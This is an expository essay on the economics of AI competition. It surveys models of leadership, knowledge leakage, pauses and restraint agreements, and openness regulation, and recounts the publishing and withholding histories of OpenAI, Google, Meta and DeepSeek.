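They set the size of an innovation and the cost of research so that growth averaged 2 percent a year and research spending 2.5 percent of output, roughly as in the post-war United States. They tried many values for the ease of imitation to see what changed, rather than estimating it from data. Their numbers describe an entire economy, so they are weak evidence of how quickly AI developers copy one another.

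### Feedback against leakage

Neither patent races nor step-by-step innovation includes the process that most concerned Yudkowsky, in which a lead speeds up its owner's research. A single equation can combine that process with leakage. The equation below is an illustration made for this purpose, and all its values are assumed:

dG/dt = a + (b − d)G

G is the capability gap between leader and follower, in points on some scale, and dG/dt is its change per year. The leader's head start in speed, a, is how many more points a year it would gain than the follower if they were level, perhaps because it owns more chips. The feedback, b, is how much each point of lead speeds up the leader. The leak rate, d, is how much each point of lead speeds up the follower by giving it more to copy.

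If d is larger than b, the gap stops changing at G = a/(d − b), where the head start and the feedback together add as much as leakage removes.

| Head start a | Feedback b | Leak rate d | Gap after one year, starting level | Gap after five years | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.2 points | 8.0 points | 8 points |
| 12 | 0 | 0.75 | 8.4 points | 15.6 points | 16 points |
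| 12 | 1 | 1.5 | 9.4 points | 22.0 points | 24 points |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 points | 60 points | no ceiling |

Halving the leak rate doubles the final gap. Adding feedback of 1 triples it, even with the leak rate unchanged. A bigger head start also increases the final gap, but the gap grows without limit only if feedback (b) at least matches the leak rate (d). When the two are equal, the gap grows by 12 points every year, and when b is larger, the growth accelerates. Even a gap that settles at 24 points could be enough for one developer to control a market.

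The last two rows of the table describe very different futures, but after a year their gaps differ by less than three points. On a noisy scale, nobody could be confident which one was happening until the leader was well ahead. The equation also measures the lead in points rather than time, and Kokotajlo found that a lead in ideas can grow while the lead in time shrinks.

The equation assumes that the leak rate stays the same as the gap widens. The rate might instead start at 1.5 and halve with every 15 points of gap, because a follower further behind understands less of what it sees. Leakage would then never remove as much as 12 points a year, so the gap would grow without limit even without feedback. If the rate halved only every 20 points, the gap would settle at about 12 points. Small differences in how well a distant follower can learn might therefore matter as much as feedback.

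### A follower that lives mostly on leaks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, wanted to know how long a country that leads in AI could pause before a rival caught up. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measured capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability is F and the follower's is F_B. The follower advances each month by

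dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0).

Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which starts from a basic speed, a_B. The factor e^(γt) makes it grow as the follower gets more computing power, and the φ terms make it grow as better AI helps with the research. Gan assumed that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year, and that research at the top of the scale is ten times as productive as at the bottom. The part after the plus sign is diffusion, Gan's term for knowledge that spreads from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower catches up.

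If the leader advances at a steady speed ν and the follower's own research advances at a steady speed a, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, as in the no-feedback case of the illustration above. Gan's value for δ is 10.6 percent a month, or about 1.3 a year, which happens to be close to the leak rate of 1.5 assumed there.

Diffusion slows as the gap between leader and follower narrows. In Gan's main case, the follower starts six months behind, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has to close the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research.

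Diffusion alone can never carry a follower past the leader. The leader stays in front as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. In Gan's main case, the follower, at the same level of capability, researches at only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader could stay ahead while devoting less than one percent of its computing power to research, though its lead would become very small. Heavy leakage therefore limits the size of the lead, but one developer can still stay first indefinitely.

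The same capability gap can also take less time to close later. Gan considered a pause in which both countries freeze their capability while their computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly broke the agreement on the first day would catch up in 12 months. If it waited a year, it would need 8.61 months, and if it waited two years, 5.74 months.

Cutting off leaks helps the leader, but perhaps less than one might expect. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Followers with the same lag can also pose very different threats. Gan kept the six-month lag but varied the kind of follower. One that kept pace through its own research alone would catch a halted leader in 6 months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4.

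These catch-up times rest on judgement, not measurement. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had offered both as judgements. He then chose δ and a_B to reproduce them, so the 81 percent follows from the two guesses. In a simpler version with constant speeds and the same 12-month catch-up time, diffusion's share rises to 94 percent if the lag is four months and falls to 58 percent if it is eight. Gan acknowledges this and calls the numbers a scenario. The model also leaves out anything the leader might learn from the follower, and such learning would make a lead last longer.

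### What rivals can observe

Whether rivals can see how far ahead the leader is also affects a race, even if they learn nothing about its methods. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states competing to build a dangerous technology. Each can improve its chances of winning by spending less on safety. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead in performance affects the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1 on their scale, the front-runner wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50.

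When each side's capability is public, states that find they are far apart compete less, much like the laggards in Harris and Vickers's model, while states that find they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. On balance, public information makes disaster less likely than private information does, except when decisiveness (m), the degree to which the race is winner-take-all, is high. The value of transparency therefore depends on m, which nobody has measured for AI.

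Delays in learning what a rival has done matter as well as secrecy. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves, and each can stop permanently at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out slowly enough, both may race forever. If they find out faster but still imperfectly, they eventually stop, but they go past that level because each would rather stop second.

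The gap between what a laboratory has built and what it has released is one source of such delay. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) represents this delay by a length of time, L. Suppose two firms are holding themselves to half their top speed and one secretly switches to full speed. If its new AI model stays internal for six months, that firm gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival sees anything. The rival then speeds up too, but it never closes the gap, because the paper's mathematical model assumes that no knowledge leaks between firms. Mutual restraint fails at any delay if the danger is low enough, and can survive any delay if the danger is high enough. At moderate levels of danger, it survives only if L is below a certain limit.

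If knowledge leaked at Gan's rate and both firms did their own research equally fast, half of the hidden lead would disappear in under seven months. But the knowledge would have to get out while the model was still internal, or soon after its release. A firm that hid both its progress and its methods would keep its lead for longer. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, this is the reason to shelve an innovation.

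The leader in Fudenberg's 1983 patent race benefits from observing rivals quickly because it can respond before a challenger draws level. In the 2026 model, quick observation instead hinders a firm that is trying to pull ahead, since its rival can see this and respond. Better information about rivals can therefore protect an existing lead while making it harder to build a new one in secret.

### Measured and guessed quantities

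Researchers can estimate the lag between leading developers and their followers from benchmark scores, which makes it the quantity closest to a real measurement, but they cannot infer the leak rate from it. In the illustrative equation, a gap that has settled at 8 points could come from a head start of 12 and a leak rate of 1.5, or from a head start of 4 and a leak rate of 0.5. The two cases would look the same until something changed, such as the leader slowing down or no longer publishing. The followers' response would then show how much they had relied on the leader.

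Computing power can also be measured in principle, although Gan used a round assumption for its growth. The strength of feedback, b, is harder to measure. Companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, but b is the extra speed that comes from being ahead. If followers use AI that is nearly as good, their research speeds up too, so b could be close to zero even if AI greatly speeds up the leader's research.

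## Economic models of the market for AI models

In the racing models, a firm collects its prize when it finishes the race, whereas an AI developer has to earn its reward by selling the use of its model, often while several rivals sell something similar. Economists who study this market are concerned with dominance in the sense of market power. They ask how many developers the market can support and what stops customers from leaving.

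### How many developers the market can pay for

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra divide the cost of an AI model into three parts. A developer pays once to train a general model, pays a smaller sum each time it adapts the model to a new field, and pays a little for computing power whenever someone uses it. Training is by far the largest cost. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, after spending on frontier training runs had roughly tripled every year for about fifteen years. The more users a model has, the less each must contribute to the training cost, which economists call an economy of scale. One training run can also serve many industries, since the same model can check code, plan a holiday and edit a letter, and economists call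 this an economy of scope.

As an invented example, suppose a model lasts a year, serving one user for that year costs $20, and 100 million people will each pay up to $120. That leaves at most $100 per user to pay for training.

| Developers sharing the market equally | Training cost per user if a model costs $1 billion | Training cost per user if a model costs $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $30 |
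| 3 | $30 | $90 |
| 4 | $40 | $120 |
| 10 | $100 | $300 |

The market can support ten developers when training a model costs $1 billion, but only three when it costs $3 billion. If the number of users also triples, it can support ten again. Korinek and Vipra likewise describe rising training costs pushing the industry towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could, while growing demand makes room for more firms. They could not tell whether costs or demand would grow faster.

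Scale favours a small number of firms, but not any particular firm. In the example, three developers can survive at the higher training cost, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which three. The largest developer also has only a limited advantage over rivals that have already trained their models. A rival can't recover what it spent on training, so it gains from selling at any price above the $20 it costs to serve each user. The largest developer has the same $20 cost, so it can't charge less without losing money on every sale. Its size helps most when the next training run is due, because it can spread the cost over more customers.

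In Bertrand competition, the extreme form of price competition, firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer, which leaves nothing for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of November 2024 was close to this, since the leading developers' prices seemed barely to cover the cost of running their models. The models were also hard to tell apart. In head-to-head comparisons, users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. An earlier draft of their paper, from September 2023, described a market led by one model, GPT-4. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

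This competition may not last, because developers cannot keep charging only what it costs to serve users and still pay to train new models. Korinek and Vipra compare it to the early years of digital platforms, when many firms accepted losses in the hope of being among the few survivors. Some AI companies soon dropped out, and Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid it $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

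Their argument depends on training being a large share of total cost, since the cost of serving each user doesn't fall as more people sign up. Azoulay and colleagues mention an informal estimate that running ChatGPT might cost more every week than it cost to train the underlying model. If serving costs are that large, a big developer has only a small advantage in cost per user.

### What could tip the market towards one firm

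A market tips when having more customers helps a firm attract still more, until it has nearly all of them. Korinek and Vipra list four forces that tipped the markets for digital platforms: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and inertia, or users' habit of staying with what they know. AI models have large economies of scale and scope. Network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people join, are much weaker, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little directly when a neighbour signs up. Inertia helps the firm that is already ahead.

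Data from users can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra doubt that it is the main way models improve. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed in 2024 that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch improves the model less than the one before. Suppose a model's error rate is 10 percent after 100 million conversations and halves each time the number of conversations quadruples. A follower with 25 million conversations has an error rate of 20 percent. If both firms then double their data, their error rates fall to about 7 and 14 percent. The leader has collected four times as much new data as the follower, yet its advantage has shrunk from ten percentage points to about seven.

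Korinek and Vipra add a fifth force, which platforms did not have. A laboratory can use its AI in its own research to develop better AI. They think this feedback could produce a lasting monopoly if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. They therefore suggest that governments could require developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. They accept that safety might rule this out once models become dangerous enough.

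Large technology companies can also control resources that smaller developers need. Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft could stifle OpenAI because, when they wrote, it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also building competing models. A company that owns a popular office suite can likewise present its own model to customers who never chose it. These arrangements can threaten competition even if no company's model is much better than the others.

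### Copyable ideas and scarce assets

Azoulay and colleagues analyze the market using a framework that the economist David Teece published in 1986. In Teece's framework, who profits from an innovation depends mainly on how easily others can copy the idea and who controls the other assets needed to sell it. These two factors combine to give four cases.

| | Other assets are easy to obtain | Other assets are scarce |
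|---|---|---|
| Ideas are easy to copy | Many firms compete, and customers get most of the benefit | Whoever owns the assets profits, even from other people's ideas |
| Ideas are hard to copy | The innovator profits while its secrets last | The innovator profits if it owns the assets, and otherwise has to share with their owners |

Azoulay and colleagues expect the industry to stay on the right-hand side. They also expect staff who change jobs to gradually spread the pioneers' secrets, which would move the industry from the bottom row to the top but leave it concentrated.

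Bostrom argued that once everyone has the same methods, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power. Similarly, if data were scarce, the owners of private collections would have an advantage, and if distribution were scarce, the advantage would go to companies that already have a browser or a messaging app on billions of devices.

The six assets they discuss are computing power, the ability to serve a model to many users, systems for safety and governance, benchmarks, training data, and feedback from users. Law can make some of these scarcer. If courts required developers to license copyrighted text, companies with plenty of money and lawyers would find it easiest to comply. Strict safety rules could favor the same companies, much as Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, increased concentration among suppliers of web services.

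Azoulay and colleagues draw some evidence from the leak of Meta's first Llama model. In early 2023 Meta offered the model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked the weights. Within a month, outsiders had built versions that followed instructions or ran on much smaller machines. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet people continued to adopt the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in large numbers. This matches the prediction in the top right of the table, but Llama was also a weaker model than GPT-4, so the leak did not test what would happen if a frontier model's weights leaked.

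In biology, by contrast, Google DeepMind's lead in predicting the shapes of proteins was open to challenge because no scarce asset protected it. Most of the training data were public, and the computing power required was within reach of a university. In 2021, soon after DeepMind's AlphaFold had transformed the field, a mainly academic team produced RoseTTAFold, a program that also predicts protein shapes.

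The framework predicts a few powerful firms but gives no particular reason to expect only one. Several companies own enormous data centres, and xAI's rapid rise suggests that a newcomer with enough money can buy the scarce assets it lacks. These assets could also lose value. Azoulay and colleagues point to methods that adapt a large model by changing only a small part of it, and to distillation from a large model into a smaller one. Either could help newcomers, although somebody still has to pay for the large model.

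### A giant that gives its models away

Azoulay and colleagues place much of their hope for competition in a "rogue" technology giant that opens its models to weaken its rivals. They have Meta in mind. A start-up can publish good ideas, but it cannot easily supply the world with models that cost billions of dollars to train. A giant can, and it may have selfish reasons to do so. It can build outsiders' improvements into its own products, attract researchers who want their work to be widely used, and influence the standards that others adopt. If it makes its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising, free models also hurt competitors that sell access to models, such as OpenAI, more than they hurt the giant.

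Korinek and Vipra give a less flattering explanation of why Meta gave away its first Llama model. Meta came late to language models and Llama was well below the frontier, so making it free was the only way it could gain influence in the market. They describe this as competition pushing the price to zero.

Azoulay and colleagues compare a rogue giant to Google, which gave its Android operating system to phone makers. Android made smartphones cheaper and more common and put some pressure on Apple's prices, but it did not lead to many new operating systems. A free frontier model might similarly help companies that build applications while making it even harder to make money from a rival model. The giant can also stop releasing its models openly. Xu, Wang and colleagues mention in the November 2026 revision of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) that Meta launched Muse Spark in April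 2026 without downloadable weights. But other companies have taken over the role of releasing open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026, and an independent evaluation put it close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### Choosing a fee and a level of openness

Xu and colleagues ask how open a developer would choose to be if it wanted to keep its customers. Their model has two periods and three companies. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model, a deployer builds an application on it, and an entrant arrives in the second period with an equally capable model. Cursor, which sells a coding tool built on several developers' models, is an example of a deployer.

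In the first period, the incumbent sets a fee, w, for each unit of use, which can be high or low. It also chooses its openness, η, meaning how much it helps others adapt the model through documentation, tools, weights and licence terms. The deployer earns θ for each unit of use and decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. Use rises in step with effort, so the deployer's profit is

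(θ − w)Q − cQ²/(1 + η),

where c sets the cost of adaptation. Profit is highest when Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c. A lower fee or more openness therefore leads to more effort and more use.

In the second period, both developers charge the low fee and open up fully, since there is no later period. The deployer picks whichever model is cheaper to adapt. Its experience makes it 1 + kQ₁ times as efficient with the incumbent's model, where Q₁ is its use in the first period and k is how much it learns from each unit of use. But the tools and information that the incumbent published make it 1 + η₁ times as efficient with the entrant's model. The deployer stays with the incumbent if kQ₁ is at least η₁.

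Xu and colleagues call this learning a "data flywheel". Here, the deployer gets better at working with a model that never improves, whereas people often use the phrase for user data that improve the model itself.

The incumbent has three sensible strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens completely to encourage use, and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but is only as open as it can be without losing the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot, which lets the incumbent be much more open and still keep the deployer. Despite its name, Dominate describes the incumbent's relationship with a single customer, and Xu and colleagues warn that it does not imply control of the market.

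The results below follow from their equations and their illustrative values: θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and full openness at 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.23 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
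| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

As learning gets stronger, the incumbent's openness falls sharply and then recovers. When learning is weak, the incumbent doesn't try to keep the deployer at the high fee, because it would have to publish almost nothing and would lose more in current sales than the later sales are worth. Once k, the strength of learning, passes about 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, so the incumbent withholds most of what it used to publish. As k rises further, experience ties the deployer more closely to the model, and the incumbent can publish a little more. Above about 0.24, the incumbent earns more by cutting the fee so that the deployer gains experience quickly.

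A developer that becomes more open may therefore be getting more confident that its customers won't leave. Outsiders who judge how healthy competition is by how much companies publish could easily mistake this openness for a sign of healthy competition.

The incumbent could also buy the deployer to stop it from switching to a rival's model. In the economic model, the merged firm opens its AI model completely because its application can no longer switch. The merger raises total welfare if learning is strong, but can lower it if learning is weak, because the application loses access to a rival model that would have been cheaper to adapt.

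### When compulsory openness backfires

If a government requires full openness from the start, an incumbent that was already following Harvest changes nothing. One following Defend has to publish more but keeps the same fee, so use rises in both periods. One following Dominate had a low fee only because it expected to keep the deployer. Full openness makes keeping the deployer impossible, so the incumbent raises the fee to earn what it can before the deployer leaves.

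With k at 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1 even though the model is now easier to adapt. In the second period the deployer switches to the entrant, and use is 14.1 instead of 13.6. Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the companies' profits plus the benefit to users. On that measure the early loss outweighs the later gain, and welfare falls from about 159 to 154, which they call an openness trap.

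In this example, the trap occurs only in a narrow range, when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. Above that range, the incumbent could be fully open and still keep the deployer by charging the low fee. When k is 0.23, the same requirement raises welfare from 61 to 154. None of these numbers comes from data, but they suggest that a government that doesn't know how strong learning is would have more to gain than to lose from the requirement.

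Whether or not the requirement lowers welfare, it leads the deployer to move to the entrant, so its effect on competition is the same in both cases. Someone concerned mainly about one company's hold on its customers might accept a small loss of welfare in return for that move.

### Rules that define or reward openness

Governments seldom demand complete openness. They are more likely to define "open source" and treat models that meet the definition more leniently. In a 2025 economic model by Tori Qiu and three co-authors, which Xu and colleagues describe, a regulator chooses such a definition and a penalty. The developer of a general AI model then decides how to release it, and a specialist decides how much work to put into fine-tuning it.

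Adding a similar rule to the model of Xu and colleagues shows why the definition matters. When k is 0.23, an unregulated incumbent chooses Defend, with openness of 0.40 and a profit of 8.33. Suppose the government rewards any developer whose openness reaches 1.0. The incumbent's most profitable way to qualify is to cut its fee to 0.5 and raise its openness to 1.07, which earns it 8.16 before the reward. A reward of about 0.2 is enough to persuade it. First-period use more than doubles, and the incumbent still keeps its customer.

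If only full openness counts, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer. It charges the high fee and earns 7.81, so the reward must be worth more than 0.5. The deployer then moves to the entrant. A looser definition therefore costs less and lowers the fee at once, but only the stricter one makes the incumbent lose the deployer. A government that only wants more published models might choose the looser definition and leave the incumbent's market power unchanged.

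A subsidy for using AI can also leave the deployer paying more. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the incumbent charges either a low fee of 0.8 or a high fee of 2.5, and the deployer receives a subsidy of 0.5 for each unit it uses. If learning was only just strong enough to make the low fee worthwhile for the incumbent, the subsidy makes it switch to the high fee and publish less. The deployer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8.

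### How far to trust the openness models

The incumbent in Xu and colleagues' model sells a hosted service. The model omits deployers who download the weights and run them themselves, as well as other companies that might host them. This is perhaps the biggest gap between the model and the real market. If full openness means publishing the weights under a permissive licence, those alternatives would limit the incumbent's fee, and it might be unable to raise the fee as the openness trap requires. The trap seems more plausible for rules that require developers to publish documentation and tools but let them keep their weights private.

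Small changes in cost can also reverse the effect of compulsory openness on welfare. In one variation, Xu and colleagues add a cost of 0.25 for every unit the deployer serves, compared with revenue of 5. When k is 0.26, compulsory openness lowers welfare without this cost but raises welfare with it.

The openness trap also depends on experience with one model being nearly useless with another. Xu and colleagues test this by adding a coefficient for how much each unit of use helps with the entrant's model. With the same fees as before, the trap disappears once this coefficient exceeds about 0.005, and Dominate disappears above 0.018. Both thresholds are small compared with the coefficient for the incumbent's own model, which can be as high as 0.27.

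It is uncertain how much experience with one model carries over to another in practice. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, some reported that the prompts, safeguards and automated workflows they had invested in made it harder to change models. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can also alter which of two models does better. But engineers can use one popular set of tools to fine-tune more than a hundred different models, and a team that has learned to test an application properly can presumably test it again with a new model. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment in which teams with different amounts of practice on one model adapt both that model and a rival model to new tasks, but no one has run it yet, so the value of k is still a guess.

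The assumption that both developers' models are equally capable, and stay that way, excludes one of the main reasons customers switch. A deployer might give up years of experience with its old model for a new one that can do something the old one can't. The assumption also excludes the possibility that the incumbent uses what it learns from customers to build a better model.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) drop this assumption. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, using monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025 on how many developers built on each one. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its weights, licence and training data. An extra 100 developers building on a model was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in its successor's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the median model scored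 0.17. That would be a large benefit, but the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models made by five companies, and popular models may have better successors for other reasons.

Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost, so developers must expect the rest to come later through better models and more users. They could not observe what openness costs a developer, so they chose cost figures that would fit how open the companies actually were. Some of the estimated future value may therefore be error in those figures, which weakens the conclusion.

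Their data on adoption are more informative. Greater openness attracted more developers to weaker models, but the effect shrank as quality rose and reached zero at a score of about 0.43. The best model in the sample scored 0.58. One possible reason is that the strongest models need so much computing power that few people can run them at home, even if they have the weights. A developer near the frontier also gives up more revenue by publishing, because it could have charged for access. The smaller gain in adoption and the larger loss of revenue both suggest that openness mainly helps companies that are trying to catch up, and that a company may stop publishing once it has caught up.

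## The historical record of publishing and withholding AI work

Jamison and Yu's data suggest that companies publish mainly while they are catching up, but the leaders' own history only partly fits that pattern. Some developers have opened their models while behind and closed them once they had something to sell. However, the most useful thing any developer has given away came from a leader.

### OpenAI becomes less open

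OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with a billion dollars in pledges and no products. OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, soon wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* dates the email to 2 January 2016. Sutskever wrote that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

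OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, when Musk was suing the company, to show that he had never thought its mission required open-sourcing advanced AI. The main text of its post leaves out two passages that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. In one, Sutskever worries about a "hard", or sudden, takeoff. He argues that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. In the other, he says that sharing everything is definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

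OpenAI sold nothing until 2020, so Sutskever can't have invented the safety argument to protect its sales. But the email also shows that he valued openness partly as a way to hire people and expected to give it up.

OpenAI soon had a financial reason to withhold its work as well. Its leaders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million in total, and other donors gave a little over $90 million. By the end of 2017 the founders had decided to create a for-profit company. Such a company could still publish its work, but investors who put in billions want a return, and it is hard to charge for something that competitors can download.

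OpenAI released its first GPT model in full, with code and weights, as the economist Daniel Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. It was more careful with GPT-2, releasing only the smallest of four versions in February 2019, with 124 million parameters, or weights. It released larger versions in May and August. In a paper quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they feared people would misuse the larger versions and wanted time to study the risks.

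The delay did little to hold back other laboratories. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type that was more than five times the size of the version OpenAI was still withholding. Several of these groups also kept their large models private, so the delay may have limited misuse more than competition. OpenAI released the largest version in November. It had found no strong evidence of misuse by then, and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate a language model even if its developer withheld it. People who couldn't afford to train a model gained most from the releases. One start-up used GPT-2 to build DeepTabNine, a code-completion tool.

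With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI began selling access and kept the weights private, but it still published a long paper on how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, because OpenAI didn't want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could easily do serious harm. By his account, then, OpenAI stopped sharing its methods mainly for commercial reasons, before the danger he had described in 2016 arrived.

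Rivals overtook the original GPT-4 within two years, even though OpenAI had withheld its methods. They could draw on older papers and use GPT-4 itself to see what was possible. Some might have overtaken it sooner with OpenAI's methods, but nobody knows how much sooner.

### Google publishes the science and OpenAI ships the product

Google was a leading AI laboratory when its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and it had no product that depended on the design. Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, ran his department like a university. His researchers published nearly 500 papers between 2019 and early 2023, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post report from May 2023.

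Google was much more cautious about products. In an interview in late 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, one of its research leaders, said it would be irresponsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI-generated material without controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later (Fortune, 2023).

In February 2023 Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work with outsiders. He said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. This is probably the clearest case of a leader's openness helping a rival to overtake it, and Dean was well placed to know. His explanation is also convenient for Google, because it leaves out the company's reluctance to release a chatbot. Anyone could have read the papers, but very few readers had the skill and money to turn them into ChatGPT, which fits Bostrom's point that a firm needs to do its own research to use other people's.

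In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further tightened its vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The report was based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, had to wait six months before publication. One researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

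Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, August 2026) that competitors copy innovations within months but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If he is right, a six-month embargo on publishing a method would cover most of the period in which the method is worth hiding, provided it doesn't leak some other way.

Withholding its methods has not kept Google ahead. Secrecy limits what rivals can take from Google, but it does not slow their own research. Google's Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. By August 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Google's models could no longer compete with the best American ones, and that some open Chinese models were also better. In October, the analyst Nick Patience (2026) again placed Google at the frontier with OpenAI and Anthropic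 in *Edition 15* of his newsletter.

### The Llama leak

On 24 February 2023, the same month that Dean told his staff to stop sharing, Meta announced its first Llama model, publishing the code and describing the training. After the weights leaked on 3 March, Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, as Björkegren recounts. On 18 July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta might have done this without the leak, but the leak had shown that promises from approved researchers were not enough to control copying of the weights.

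Outsiders gained a capable model that they could alter and run themselves, and Meta gained from what they did with it. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, a program for running Llama on an ordinary laptop. More than three years later, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends llama.cpp among the programs for running Meta's latest open model. Meta got this work for free, but so did its competitors, since llama.cpp also runs models from Alibaba, Mistral and others.

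The early popularity of Meta's Llama models did not give the company lasting control of open AI. People had downloaded the models nearly 350 million times by 2024, but developers can move from one open model to another, and many did. Xu and colleagues note that by August 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, counted more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

In a public letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that giving models away would not undercut Meta's revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. More recently he has attacked rivals' prices, complaining that these companies have "very high margins" (quoted in *Meta Sparks A Price War*).

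### DeepSeek publishes a method that OpenAI had kept secret

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for good results, but it did not publish the details of its method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

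The researchers started with a general language model and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model tried each problem several times. Training made it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for that problem, and less likely to produce the others. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason for longer and check its own steps without any worked examples from people. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. For R1 itself, the researchers added some worked examples, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

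DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked for it, which could save another laboratory months of failed experiments. It used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Llama and Qwen, which Meta and Alibaba had given away, and it gave away the resulting models too. Within days, Hugging Face began a public project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had kept private.

Laboratories that already trained large models could use the method in DeepSeek's paper almost at once. It is unclear how much they needed the paper, because Moonshot AI described a similar approach in the same week and several teams were apparently close to the answer already. OpenAI had kept the method secret for about four months.

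Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gave only temporary protection in a field changing this quickly. He thought the company's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned, and that publishing helped to attract talented people. Sutskever had made a similar remark about recruitment, but Liang did not describe openness as a phase.

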